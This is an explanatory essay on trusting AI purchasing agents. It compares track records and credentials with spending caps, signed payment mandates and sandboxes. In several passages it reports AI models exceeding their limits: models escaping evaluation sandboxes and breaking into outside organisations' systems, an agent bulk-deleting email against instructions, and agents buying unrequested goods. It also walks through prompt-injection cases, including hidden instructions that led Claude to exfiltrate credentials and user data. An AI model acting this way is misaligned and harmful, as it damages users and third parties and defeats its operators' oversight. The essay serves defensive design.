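# Trust in AI agents: track records, tests and credentials compared with spending caps and sandboxes

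## What does it mean to trust an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the instructions, tools and permissions that let it take actions, such as sending a message, changing a file or paying an invoice. People and companies now give agents money to spend and let them deal with strangers, including other agents. There are two broad ways to make this safe enough to be worth doing. One is containment, which uses controls outside the model to limit what an agent can do. A spending cap limits the money it can commit, and a sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts the files, programs and networks it can reach. The other is evidence about how the agent is likely to behave, which can come from a track record of past work, an evaluation (a test under set conditions) or a credential (a signed statement by an issuer about the agent's identity, authority or tested competence).

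A small manufacturer might use an AI agent to order supplies such as packaging, gloves, printer toner and occasional replacement parts. The agent reads the stock list each morning, searches for sellers, compares offers and pays. Many of the sellers are new to the company. The company is the agent's operator, the party that runs it and must answer for what it does.

Three parties have to decide whether to trust this agent. The company must decide how much the agent may buy before a person reviews the order, and it stands to lose money on wrong goods, inflated prices and fake shops. The payment platform must decide whether to treat the agent's instructions as the company's own, knowing that the company may dispute the charge later. The seller must decide whether to ship, and may lose the goods if the order turns out to be unauthorized. These parties also have different information. The company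 can read the agent's instructions and logs, the platform sees payments from many customers, and the seller may see little more than a name and an order. They could therefore reasonably reach different verdicts on the same agent.

### Trust, reliance and protection

For these decisions, trusting an agent means accepting exposure to what it does because of how you expect it to behave. A seller who has already received an irrevocable payment has very little exposure to the agent and hardly needs to trust it. A company that hands over its bank details with no idea what the agent will do is gambling rather than trusting, because it has no expectation to rely on.

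Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguishes trust from mere reliance. People with nowhere else to buy food may keep relying on the local shop after someone has poisoned goods on its shelves, even though they no longer trust it. We can rely on someone because of their habits, fears or desire for profit, but for Baier, trusting them means relying on their good will. A person who trusts can therefore be betrayed, not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours, who told the time by his regular habits, might have been disappointed if he had overslept, but he would not have betrayed them.

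Baier first defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explained that by "accepted" she had never meant a voluntary act like accepting an offer of marriage. A company that installs a purchasing agent and keeps its default permissions has therefore accepted vulnerability in this sense, even if no one there thought about it.

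Baier then refined the account into a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C and B has some discretion in looking after it. Her example of failure is a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting. His good will may be perfect, but he has taken on more than the parents gave him to do. Discretion also makes trust useful. If the company specified the seller, item and price of every order, it could use an order form instead of an agent. But discretion can also hide bad conduct, because the person who granted it cannot easily tell an abuse from an honest judgement. An agent that overpays by 8% on every order may look much like one that is doing its job.

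Baier's account is hard to apply to AI because it involves good will. She allowed that the trusted party could be artificial, but she was thinking of firms and nations, which have people in them. A company using an agent to buy toner does not need to settle whether a model can bear anyone good will, so the working definition above leaves good will out. As a result, some of what engineers call trust in agents would count, on Baier's terms, as reliance rather than trust.

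Russell Hardin's account of trust in *Internet Capital* (2004) does not require good will. On his view, I trust you when we have an ongoing relationship and I am confident that you value it enough to want it to continue, because you then have a reason to count my interests among your own. He called this encapsulated interest. The account fits the company behind the purchasing agent fairly well, because a manufacturer that needs gloves every month has a reason to treat its supplier decently, but it fits the software less well, since it is not clear that the agent has any stake in next month's order. The seller may also be unable to find the company. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that the identity an agent shows to the market need not have any lasting tie to a person or organisation that others can hold to account. Hardin already doubted that encapsulated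 interest would work online between people with no relationship offline. He listed third-party certification among the devices people use when they must rely on someone they do not trust in his strong sense, and credentials do roughly the same job for agents.

Hardin also thought it "pointless to speak of trust" when the other party is acting at gunpoint, so that there is almost no risk of default. A company that gives its agent a prepaid card with $50 on it, and nothing else of value, is in a milder version of that position, because it can lose no more than $50 whatever the agent does. Hardin also warned that without risk, people may wrongly suppose they have learned how someone will behave. By the same reasoning, a year of service by an agent that was unable to do much harm shows less about how it will behave than the length of service suggests.

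### The chance of a failure and its cost

Two quantities hide inside the question of whether to trust the purchasing agent with an order. One is the chance that the order goes wrong, p. The other is the loss if it does, L. Their product is the average loss per task that the company should expect over many tasks:

expected loss = p × L

If the agent botches 1% of its orders and each botched order costs $500, the expected loss is 0.01 × $500, or $5 an order. Over a thousand orders, the company can expect about ten failures and $5,000 in losses. It comes out ahead if the agent saves more than $5 of staff time on each order.

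Containment reduces L. If the company caps each order at $100 and has nothing else at risk, the expected loss falls to at most $1, even if the company learns nothing about the agent. Records, tests and credentials help the company estimate p. To reduce the expected loss to $1 with L still at $500, the company would need an agent that fails on 0.2% of orders, and good grounds for believing that figure. Evidence helps the company choose a better agent or reject a bad one, but it does not by itself make an agent more reliable.

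The division between containment and evidence is slightly too simple, because a list of approved sellers is a form of containment that also lowers the chance that the agent meets a fraudster. It is still accurate enough to show what each approach must do. Limits have to work when the agent fails, and evidence has to predict how often it will fail.

Expected loss can hide how bad the worst case is, so the worst case should be considered separately. A 1% chance of losing $500 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000 both have an expected loss of $5, but a small manufacturer that could easily absorb the first loss might not survive the second. The failure probability p may also differ between small and large transactions. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, describe "last-mile betrayal", in which a party builds up a good reputation on small transactions and then defects on a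 large one. A 1% failure rate on $20 orders is therefore weak evidence about a $5,000 order if whoever controls the agent has been waiting for a large order to exploit.

The kind of task matters to both quantities. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats handing over a task as a risk assessment that trust can moderate, and lists the task properties that should enter into it. Criticality (how bad a failure would be) and reversibility both affect L, since the company can send back a box of gloves more easily than it can recover a bank transfer. Verifiability affects how well anyone can know p. A clerk can count the boxes when they arrive, but checking whether the agent found the best available price means doing the search again. Tomašev and colleagues also call for trust calibration, meaning that the trust someone places in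 an agent should match its true capabilities. In the notation here, the company's estimate of p should match the agent's actual p. A company that believes p is 0.1% when it is really 1% will plan for an average loss of 50 cents a task and suffer one of $5.

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard that uses blockchains to let agents find and assess one another. It calls for security in proportion to the value at risk, from low-risk tasks like ordering a pizza to high-risk ones like medical diagnosis. This rule is sensible, but it assumes that someone can tell in advance how much a task puts at risk.

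### Three ways to fail

So far p has stood for a single chance of failure, but the purchasing agent can fail in different ways. It may be incompetent and order toner that doesn't fit the printer. It may be competent but overstep its instructions, as the babysitter with the purple paint did. For example, when told to restock gloves, it might find a good discount and buy three years' supply. Or others may manipulate it. A seller can hide an instruction in a product page telling any visiting agent to choose the premium version or send payment to a different account. This is called prompt injection, and it works because language models take in instructions and ordinary text through the same channel.

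An agent can be strong on one of these and weak on another, and obedience can even make the weakness worse. Hu and Rong write that an attacker can take over a model by planting a directive in its input, because the model readily follows what it finds there. They also cite evidence that models tend to tell people what they want to hear and that small nudges can shift their behaviour, so a clever counterparty might lead an agent away from its task over the course of a conversation. They conclude that an agent with a good reputation can still be made to act against its usual conduct in the middle of a job.

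An agent's failure rate can depend heavily on who it deals with. Suppose the purchasing agent gets 99 out of 100 orders right when the seller is honest, but falls for a hostile seller's planted instruction 30 times out of 100. If one seller in fifty is hostile, the overall failure rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 30%, or about 1.6%. If the trick spreads and one seller in five tries it, the same agent fails 6.8% of the time. A record from honest sellers would have shown 99% success without revealing this weakness, so anyone who quotes a value for p should also say which failures it covers and with what kind of counterparties.

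The three parties also weigh these failures differently. The seller can tolerate a buyer that chooses badly, as long as it has authority to buy and the payment stands, but the company has to care about all the failures.

### What the agent's name covers

Suppose a packaging supplier has dealt happily with a company's purchasing agent for a year. Under that one name, it has been dealing with several things, any of which can change without notice. The model reads and chooses, and its developer may replace it with a new version overnight. The instructions set the task, and an employee can delete "never prepay a new seller" in a few seconds. The tools determine how much harm a bad choice can do, since the same model can lose far more with access to bank transfers than with a prepaid card. The memory holds the notes and past exchanges that the agent carries from one task to the next. It changes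 with every order, and a false claim that a seller plants there in March may steer a purchase in June. The operator isn't strictly part of the agent, but counterparties tend to judge the two together, and if the company sells the agent along with its accounts, the new owner also gets its good reputation.

Any evidence about p is evidence about the particular combination that produced it. Hu and Rong therefore recommend that platforms reassess trust when an agent gets new model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), changes owner or suffers a security incident, and that they treat major updates as a period of probation. Gatta and colleagues distinguish the level of a reputation from its maturity, meaning how much observed history stands behind it. When the developer swaps the model, the public score and the count of past orders stay the same, but much less of that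 history may apply to the new model. Small changes are harder to handle, because it isn't sensible to restart an agent's record every time someone rewords a sentence in its instructions, but even one reworded sentence can change what the agent does.

### Six grounds for trust between agents

When the seller is itself an agent, software decides whether to trust, and the rules of the protocol through which the two agents communicate replace much of the human judgement. Hu and Rong sort the possible grounds for such trust into six. A brief is a signed credential, such as a bank's certificate that the purchasing agent acts for the company. A claim is the agent's own description of itself, which takes almost no effort to make and which nobody has checked. Proof is cryptographic evidence that a certain action took place or a certain program ran, though an agent can correctly prove that it carried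 out a harmful policy. Stake is money that the agent or its operator deposits and can lose for misconduct. Reputation is pooled feedback from earlier dealings, and constraint is a limit on what the agent can do. Briefs, claims, proofs and reputation all inform p, though some are much stronger evidence than others, while constraint mainly bounds L. Stake affects both, because the prospect of losing a deposit discourages misconduct and the deposit can compensate a victim. Hu and Rong conclude that none of the six is sufficient alone, but they base this on a comparison of protocol designs and known attacks, without measurements of agents at work. They describe constraint as "a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it", and observe that it moves trust from the agent to the framework around it. A company that depends on a spending cap therefore has to know a good deal about the cap, even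 if it knows very little about its purchasing agent.

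## What do spending caps and sandboxes guarantee?

A spending cap guarantees that an agent cannot spend more than a set amount through a particular payment route, whatever it tries, as long as something it cannot influence checks each payment before the money moves. An instruction to the agent such as "never spend more than $100" is not a cap in this sense, because the model may misread it or follow a seller's planted text instead. The rule becomes a cap when a bank or payment company enforces it, for example by declining a charge of $101.

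### A capped purchase, step by step

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent needs ten boxes of gloves, which cost about $84. The simplest way to limit its spending is to load $500 onto a prepaid card and give the agent only that card. The card issuer declines any charge above the balance, without needing to know who is buying or why. This is a strong guarantee unless the company switches on automatic top-ups, which let the agent spend another $500 each time it empties the card.

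A restricted payment token stands in for a card but works only under the conditions attached to it. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that one named seller can charge, up to a maximum amount and until an expiry date, without seeing the card number. The agent can also revoke it. The sample token in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a $10 limit, lasts 24 hours and includes a running total of what the seller has charged, so a thief who stole it would gain very little.

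According to Stripe, however, the agent itself sets the token's maximum to match the transaction total. (Stripe uses "agent" for the whole shopping application, so ordinary code may handle this step.) If the agent decides to buy $900 worth of toner, the maximum will be $900. This protects the company from a seller who charges too much, but guarding against an agent that orders too much requires a limit that the agent cannot set.

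Card networks can enforce such a limit. In American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, Viraj Gupta of Stripe describes tokens from Visa and Mastercard that work at many sellers and are "scoped to the customer's intent". He says the network handles verification and authorization. His description leaves open the hard part of 
turning a customer's intent into something the network can check.

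Google created the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) largely to deal with this. AP2 is an open set of rules for how agents, shops and payment companies exchange signed permissions. Its *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the aim as constraining agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy". AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats preventing prompt injection as infeasible for now, and so counts every agent as a potential attacker.

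AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out what happens when the buyer won't be there to approve the final order. Before the agent starts, someone at the company reviews and approves the proposed limits on a screen controlled by ordinary software, with no language model involved. This produces two signed permissions, which AP2 calls mandates. One limits what the agent can buy, for example ten boxes of either of two glove models from any of three sellers. The other limits the payment, for example to no more than $100, paid to one of those sellers before midnight. Both contain the agent's public cryptographic key, so a thief who copies the mandates cannot use them without the matching private key.

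Once the agent chooses a seller, the seller returns a signed statement of the goods and the price, and the agent signs a final pair of mandates that apply only to that basket. The digital wallet, or whichever company holds the card details, compares the payment with the approved limits and releases a payment token only if the payment complies. The seller compares the basket with the limits on goods. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this basket and takes the money, and the agent receives signed receipts. AP2 requires all these checks to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same answer to the same input, even at a company that uses an AI agent for the rest of its dealings.

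| Limit on the glove order | Who checks it | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| $500 on the card | The card issuer | The balance |
| No more than $100 for this order | The wallet, and the card network if one takes part | The signed limit and the price |
| Three permitted sellers | The wallet and the seller | The signed list |
| Ten boxes of an acceptable model | The seller | The signed limit and the basket |
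| No more than $400 across the month's orders | The wallet, and the card network if one takes part | A running total of earlier orders |

If a checker doesn't recognize a kind of limit, it must treat the order as failing that limit, which is the safe default. It can also ask the buyer to come back and approve the order in person. The limits on goods are less secure because the seller checks them and profits from the sale. A dishonest seller could skip that check, and the wallet might not detect this, because it normally receives the payment limits but not the contents of the basket. The $100 ceiling would still hold, but the company would have to complain afterward to enforce the limits on goods.

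None of these limits checks whether an order is a good one. An agent that pays $99 for $84 worth of gloves passes every check in the table. AP2's security guidance acknowledges this and says only that the limits bound the worst case when an agent chooses badly.

### Limits that need a memory

Anyone can check a limit on a single order by looking at that order. But if that is the only limit, an agent stuck in a loop can place 50 orders of $99 each, all within the limit, and spend $4,950. To prevent this, the company also needs a limit on spending per period, and someone has to track the total.

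AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives the rule for enforcing a budget. The checker adds the new amount to everything the agent has already spent under the mandate, approves the payment only if the sum is within the budget, and then updates the total. If the agent has spent $330 of a $400 budget, an $84 order fails because the total would be $414. Not every product does this check. Farigate, a small vendor whose gateway verifies AP2 permissions, records budget and recurrence limits as evidence but has so far left their enforcement to a later version. If a company relied on that gateway alone, its agent could exceed a signed monthly budget.

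Simultaneous orders cause a related problem. An agent under a hostile seller's influence could present the same $100 permission to two shops before either replied, and buy $168 worth of gloves. AP2 relies first on the shopping agent to prevent this, by requiring it not to sign a second order until it has a receipt rejecting the first. Wallets, networks and processors "may" refuse overlapping orders but are not required to. It is odd to make the agent the main defence, since AP2 also counts it as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests making this work by having ordinary code check each order before releasing the agent's signature. The guarantee then depends on the model being unable to bypass that code.

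A spending cap can also fail because of confusion over units. AP2's description of payment limits defines the maximum for an order as a whole number of cents, but then gives 100.50 as an example, which looks like dollars. A fuller example further down uses 20000 to mean $200. If the company uses one convention and the wallet's software uses the other, the cap will be wrong by a factor of 100, and a $100 cap could become a $10,000 cap. A company can easily check for this by trying to exceed its own limit before the agent does.

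### The shirt nobody asked for

A user may not get their money back even with a complete set of signed records. Luitel imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it (*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, 2026, republished by Fortune from The Conversation in August). The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task.

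A $30 cap would not have helped, because the price was within the limit. The user had given the application standing permission to use the account, perhaps weeks earlier, and that permission still worked at the checkout. The retailer could not see the instruction not to buy, because only the agent provider had it.

Luitel proposes sending the restriction with the request. The provider would turn the user's words into a rule that other companies' systems can read, and the user would approve it. The provider would then sign a record linking the account, the agent and the task. Every company's records would include a reference number for that task, and the retailer would check the rule before completing the sale. A rule against buying would stop the order even if the application had wider access to the account.

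AP2 already has some of this. A seller that insisted on a valid AP2 permission would have refused the shirt order, since the user had never signed one for a shirt. But a seller that accepts the standing permission will complete the sale, and then the records can only serve as evidence in a later dispute. As Luitel points out, AP2 does not determine who bears the loss. The specification also does not cover how a dispute proceeds, how long each company must keep its records or how anyone retrieves them. A company that wants its money back still depends on the card network's rules, the seller's returns policy or a court.

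The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, addresses part of the problem. It would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, to find or develop ways of verifying that a user delegated authority to an agent. Luitel objects that the bill does not expressly require evidence that links one company's systems to the next. NIST's draft paper of February 2026 begins with agents working inside an organization and leaves for later those from untrusted outside sources, such as a stranger's purchasing agent dealing with a shop.

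### Files, networks and virtual machines

An agent can also do damage without spending money, for example by deleting files or sending them to the wrong place. Sandboxes are meant to limit this kind of damage. *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes three designs in detail, including several ways they went wrong. Anthropic calls the most damage a failure could do the "blast radius", which corresponds to the size of the loss, L, rather than its probability.

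In the first design, for the claude.ai chat service, code that Claude writes runs in a container, a walled-off workspace on Anthropic's servers. The container lasts for one session and can't access the user's files. Very little can go wrong on the user's computer because nothing runs there, but the agent also can't do much for someone whose work is on that computer.

Claude Code, an agent for programmers that works on the user's own machine, originally asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and gave each one less attention as the number of requests grew. So it added a sandbox that the computer's operating system enforces. Inside the sandbox, the agent can read files and can write within the project folder, but it has no network access by default. Because the sandbox blocks the more dangerous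 actions, the agent can do most of its work without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

Neither figure measures safety directly. Most of a coding agent's requests are probably harmless, so a careful reviewer might also approve 93% of them, and Anthropic does not report how many of the approvals were mistakes. The 84% measures how much less often the agent interrupts people. A programmer who used to see 100 prompts a day would now see 16, and may read those more carefully. People could also tire of approving signed spending limits. A clerk who has to sign a new mandate for every box of gloves will probably stop reading them, and the signatures will then no longer show that anyone checked the terms.

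Anthropic built its third design, for Claude Cowork, for office workers, who can't be expected to judge whether a line of code is safe. The code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. The only parts of the real computer visible from inside are a folder the user chooses to share and a folder of Claude's own settings. Passwords and other login details stay outside the virtual machine. The shared folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. If the manufacturer shared its accounts folder as read-only, the agent could not corrupt the accounts, but it could still read them and pass on their contents if it had any way to send data out.

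This stronger isolation caused two problems. At first the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so the product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic later moved the part that handles conversation and planning outside and kept code execution inside, which it says made little difference to security. Companies also found that their own security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. They can collect logs afterwards but can't watch events as they happen, so in this case containment removed some of the evidence they would use to judge the agent.

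Unlike spending caps and sandboxes, defences inside the model can only make bad behaviour less likely. Anthropic reports that on one test of resistance to prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt their approach over 100 attempts. An automatic reviewer that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions misses about 17% of the actions that overstep the agent's task. These defences are useful, but a determined attacker can keep trying. A rule that blocks all network access works the same way on the hundredth attempt as on the first, unless the attacker finds a flaw in the rule.

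During an internal security exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that looked routine but contained a hidden instruction to send secret login details to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences detected nothing unusual because the instruction had come from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic would have stopped Claude from sending the details.

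### When a limit breaks, and when it holds

A limit can fail to prevent what it was supposed to rule out, for example if a wallet doesn't update its running total or a program escapes the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code from a downloaded project run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust the project. Anthropic fixed them by postponing the risky steps until after the user had agreed. In Anthropic's experience, well-established isolation software has held up, while the newer parts it wrote itself have broken. A spending cap that a company builds itself may be vulnerable for the same reason.

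Sandboxes failed more seriously in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July the company's models got around the controls isolating them from the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during evaluations and gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. Both companies were testing their models' hacking abilities, so these cases are poor evidence of how often an agent with a routine job, such as ordering toner, would get out of its sandbox. They do show that a sandbox's guarantee is only as good as the software's configuration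 and the organization responsible for it.

An agent can also cause harm without breaking its limits. Claude Cowork needs to contact one of Anthropic's online services to work, so its sandbox permitted traffic to that service. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could lead Claude to send a user's data to someone else through the service. Anthropic said the sandbox had "worked perfectly" even though the data was exfiltrated.

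Anthropic drew the general lesson that permission to contact a service is permission to use everything the service can do. If the manufacturer lets its agent send email to ask suppliers for quotes, the agent can also send the customer list to a stranger, accept an offer, or insult the firm's best supplier. A rule that checks only whether an email goes through the approved mail server would allow all of these emails.

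A company can find a broken limit by testing whether the agent or a tester can get past it, and an engineer can then repair it. If the agent does harm within a limit that holds, the company has to tighten the limit or find some other protection. Anthropic tightened its limit, and now restricts what Cowork can do with the service as well as whether Cowork can reach it. Harm within a limit is also harder to discover, because the logs contain only permitted actions. A payment of $84 to an approved seller looks the same whether the agent bought gloves because the company was running out or because it followed a planted instruction.

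### A thousand small losses

Harm within limits can become very large when many agents share a fault. Suppose 1,000 small companies use the same purchasing agent, each with a cap of $200 a day. One night the vendor releases a bad update, or someone plants an instruction on a website that all the agents visit, and every agent spends its full allowance at a fake shop:

1,000 agents × $200 a day = $200,000 a day

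If the fault appears on Friday evening and nobody acts until Monday evening, the loss comes to $600,000, even though no agent has exceeded its cap. In general, the caps limit the total loss to N × c × t, where N is the number of agents that share the fault, c is the daily cap and t is the number of days until someone stops them. The companies chose c but may not have considered N or t.

Average losses can hide the risk that agents will fail together. If each of the 1,000 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing its full $200 on any given day, the expected total loss is $200 a day, whether they fail independently or together. If the failures are independent, about one company loses its $200 on a typical day, and the chance that more than ten do is roughly one in 100 million. If all the agents fail together, they lose nothing on 999 days out of 1,000 and $200,000 on the other day. Anyone looking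 only at past averages could mistake this risk for that of independent failures or, after a year without losses, conclude that there is no risk.

Each company loses $200, which it can probably absorb and may dismiss as a bad purchase, but a payment platform that has promised to refund its customers loses the whole $200,000. The platform can also spot the problem more easily, because it can see hundreds of agents paying the same unfamiliar shop within an hour. It could cap the agents' combined spending, for example by pausing payments to any new seller once they have spent a total of $10,000 there. That would cut the loss from $200,000 to roughly $10,000, plus any payments already under way, but it would also sometimes delay orders at an honest new shop that had just become popular.

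The same multiplication can happen inside one company. Dakota, a payments vendor, notes in its documentation that when each approved seller has its own budget, adding a seller adds a budget. An agent with $200 a day for each of five sellers can spend $1,000 a day, and if an employee approves a sixth, the total rises to $1,200 though nobody changed a limit. So Dakota doesn't let a customer add a seller unless there is also a cap on the combined amount or the number of payments. Limits add up in the same way across five agents with $200 each, or across five cards used by one agent.

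### What a spending cap does not count

A spending cap limits only the money that leaves through the payments it covers, and an agent can do harm in other ways. If C is the cap and U is all other harm, the worst case is C + U, and lowering C does not reduce U.

A spending cap doesn't limit every loss an agent can cause. An agent can send a supplier the company's price list or its customers' addresses without spending anything. It can also sign a contract that exceeds the cap over time. If it signs up for a cleaning service at $40 a month for three years, a $100 cap allows the first payment, but the company may have committed itself to $1,440. A payment limit might later block the remaining instalments, but the company might still owe them. An agent can also cause losses by failing to buy something. If it forgets to order a $15 part and a production line stops for a day, the company could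 lose thousands of dollars. A cap can even cause such a loss by blocking a $110 order for something the factory needs that morning.

Other people's losses don't count against the cap either. A purchasing agent could place and cancel dozens of orders with a small supplier, who would pack the goods each time while the operator paid nothing. A limit on spending would not have counted the harm to the organizations whose systems the OpenAI and Anthropic models entered in 2026. Operators choosing a cap also have less reason to consider other people's losses than their own.

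Limits on files, networks and tools can reduce some of this other harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body, states that the potential damage from a failure "scales directly" with the trust and permissions a user has granted. So to estimate its worst case, the manufacturer has to go through everything the agent can read, send, sign and delete, as well as what it can spend. If an agent with a $50 prepaid card also has the password to the company's email account, the card's balance is almost no guide to the worst the agent could do.

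## Could limits be enough on their own?

Limits are enough on their own when a task involves little money, is easy to undo and check, and is isolated from other systems. Some people who design payment systems for agents go much further, arguing that nobody can predict what an agent will do, so operators and counterparties should largely stop judging agents by their past and focus on how much an agent could cost them.

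### The case against prediction

*Trust Infrastructure for Probabilistic Agents* (2026), an unsigned draft essay, makes the fullest case that limits could be enough on their own. According to the essay, credit scoring works on people because a borrower's preferences and incentives are fairly stable. An AI agent may respond differently to the same request on two runs, its developer can change the model without telling anyone, and it can face situations unlike any it has handled before. The essay argues that punishment doesn't work either, because an agent with a bad reputation can shut down and return under a new identity for almost nothing. It concludes that a counterparty should instead ask how much it could lose and who would cover the loss.

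Variation between runs is a weak reason to give up on prediction. Insurers can't tell which drivers will crash next year, but they can estimate how many will, and the failure rate p is the same kind of estimate. Model updates and unfamiliar situations are a bigger problem, because an old failure rate may no longer apply.

As Hu and Rong warned, attackers can also use prompt injection to hijack an agent with an excellent record. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers may never fully prevent this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents this way. All 13 models were vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for those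 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer would want to know about this 17-fold difference, but even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

A hard limit works without anyone having to predict how an agent will behave. ATXP's *Financial Zero Trust for AI Agents* borrows a principle from network security, where "zero trust" means checking every request and assuming that an attacker will get in somewhere. It advises operators to assume that each agent will eventually misbehave, and to give it only what its task should cost, such as five cents for ten web searches. ATXP sells accounts with built-in spending ceilings, so it has an interest in this advice, but the reasoning is sound and is the same as for the $50 prepaid card. A reputation score sets no such ceiling, and *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer that decides to pay directly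 from a score may put any amount at risk.

Security researchers have made a similar case for tasks other than payments. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They think a system may be secure even if its model is vulnerable, provided that untrusted text can never trigger a harmful action once the agent has read it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes a security test that can be checked by mathematical proof. The test compares the agent with a hypothetical version that follows the same plan but never follows instructions in untrusted text. Because it assumes the worst possible model, nobody has to estimate how often the real model would follow such instructions.

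### Two agents under one cap

A limit does not tell an operator which agent to use. Suppose the manufacturer is choosing between two purchasing agents and would give either one a $50 cap per order. One fails on 1% of orders and the other on 10%, and each failure loses the full $50. Both look equally safe, because neither can lose more than $50 on an order, but their expected losses are very different:

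1% failures: 0.01 × $50 = $0.50 an order

10% failures: 0.10 × $50 = $5 an order

Over 1,000 orders, that comes to $500 for the more reliable agent and $5,000 for the other. If each agent saves $3 of staff time per order, the company gains $2,500 with the first and loses $2,000 with the second.

Real models can differ at least as much. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both passed all 27 tasks that tested whether they could buy what they needed within a budget. On the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers, Opus passed 25 and Sonnet passed seven. In the nine cases where a seller asked them to pay again for data they had already bought, Opus always refused and Sonnet always paid.

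In one of these tasks, both models had a budget of 2.4 cents. Sonnet paid a tenth of a cent for a filing it had already bought and spent 1.3 cents in total. Opus refused to pay again, bought the filing from another seller for one cent and spent 2.2 cents. The benchmark failed Sonnet and passed Opus. Sonnet's choice was cheaper and may have been reasonable on that task, but sellers who learn that an agent always pays twice can easily exploit it. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and they work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway they used to reach the models, so the exact scores need independent confirmation.

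A defender of containment could reply that the company should respond to these findings by adding limits. In the benchmark, 112 of the 141 scams were repeat charges or charges above the listed price, and ordinary code could block many of them by checking each payment against past receipts and a price list. Chen and colleagues recommend such checks, but they also recommend basing each model's spending authority on its measured performance.

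The company could also limit losses directly by dropping any agent after four failed orders, a loss of $200. On average, the agent with 10% failures would last 40 orders and the one with 1% failures would last 400. But someone would have to count the failures, so the company would in effect be keeping a track record. Trying out every agent in a large market this way would also be slow. Tomašev and colleagues take nearly the opposite view from the essay, and call trust and reputation the foundation of delegation at scale, partly because they reduce the friction of dealing with strangers.

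### Choosing the number

The company also has to choose the cap. It can do this without estimating p if it picks an amount it is willing to lose completely. This is easy for ten web searches, but a purchasing agent that places $500 orders needs a cap of at least $500. If an agent saves $3 an order and each failure loses the full cap, the agent is worth using with a $50 cap only if it fails on fewer than 6% of orders. With a $500 cap, it has to fail on fewer than 0.6%, so even the agent with 1% failures costs more than it saves.

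The essay's sample certificate lists a loss limit of $10,000 a day and a reserve of $50,000. These figures help a counterparty judge whether the operator could cover a day of heavy losses, but they don't show whether the agent is worth using. The essay's formula for expected loss includes the chance that the agent does something harmful, so using it still requires an estimate of that chance, despite the essay's argument against prediction.

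To choose a limit, an operator also needs to know what different actions could cost. Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, tested a system that puts a price on each risky action an agent proposes, and allows it only if enough of a fixed risk budget remains. Chen replayed 360 sets of database actions that three models had proposed. With a budget of 5,250 units, the system blocked every risky action and the average loss was zero. At 6,250 units, the average loss was $227. At 6,500 units, 4% more, destructive actions got through in 53% of runs and the average loss rose to $947. An operator who didn't know about this jump could easily set the budget slightly too high.

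In Chen's simulated refund desk, a simple cap reduced the average loss only from $302 to $287. Chen designed the five scenarios, so these amounts are weak evidence about real refund desks. The simulation also counts a loss when the system wrongly refuses a legitimate request. Otherwise, a system that blocked everything would have done best. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes the same difficulty more generally, noting that controls on what an agent may do can give firm guarantees, but someone has to specify them carefully.

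### Work that needs dangerous access

Some useful work requires giving an agent enough access to do more harm than the operator could accept. *Trust Issues Could Make or Break Agentic Commerce* (Stewart Gloster, Dhamani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Summer Yue, a director at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an agent manage her email. She told it to confirm before acting, but it lost track of the instruction and began deleting messages in bulk. The paper also cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can be tricked into sending private data to an attacker. The manufacturer's agent has all three if it can read suppliers' emails, look up the company's costs and send replies.

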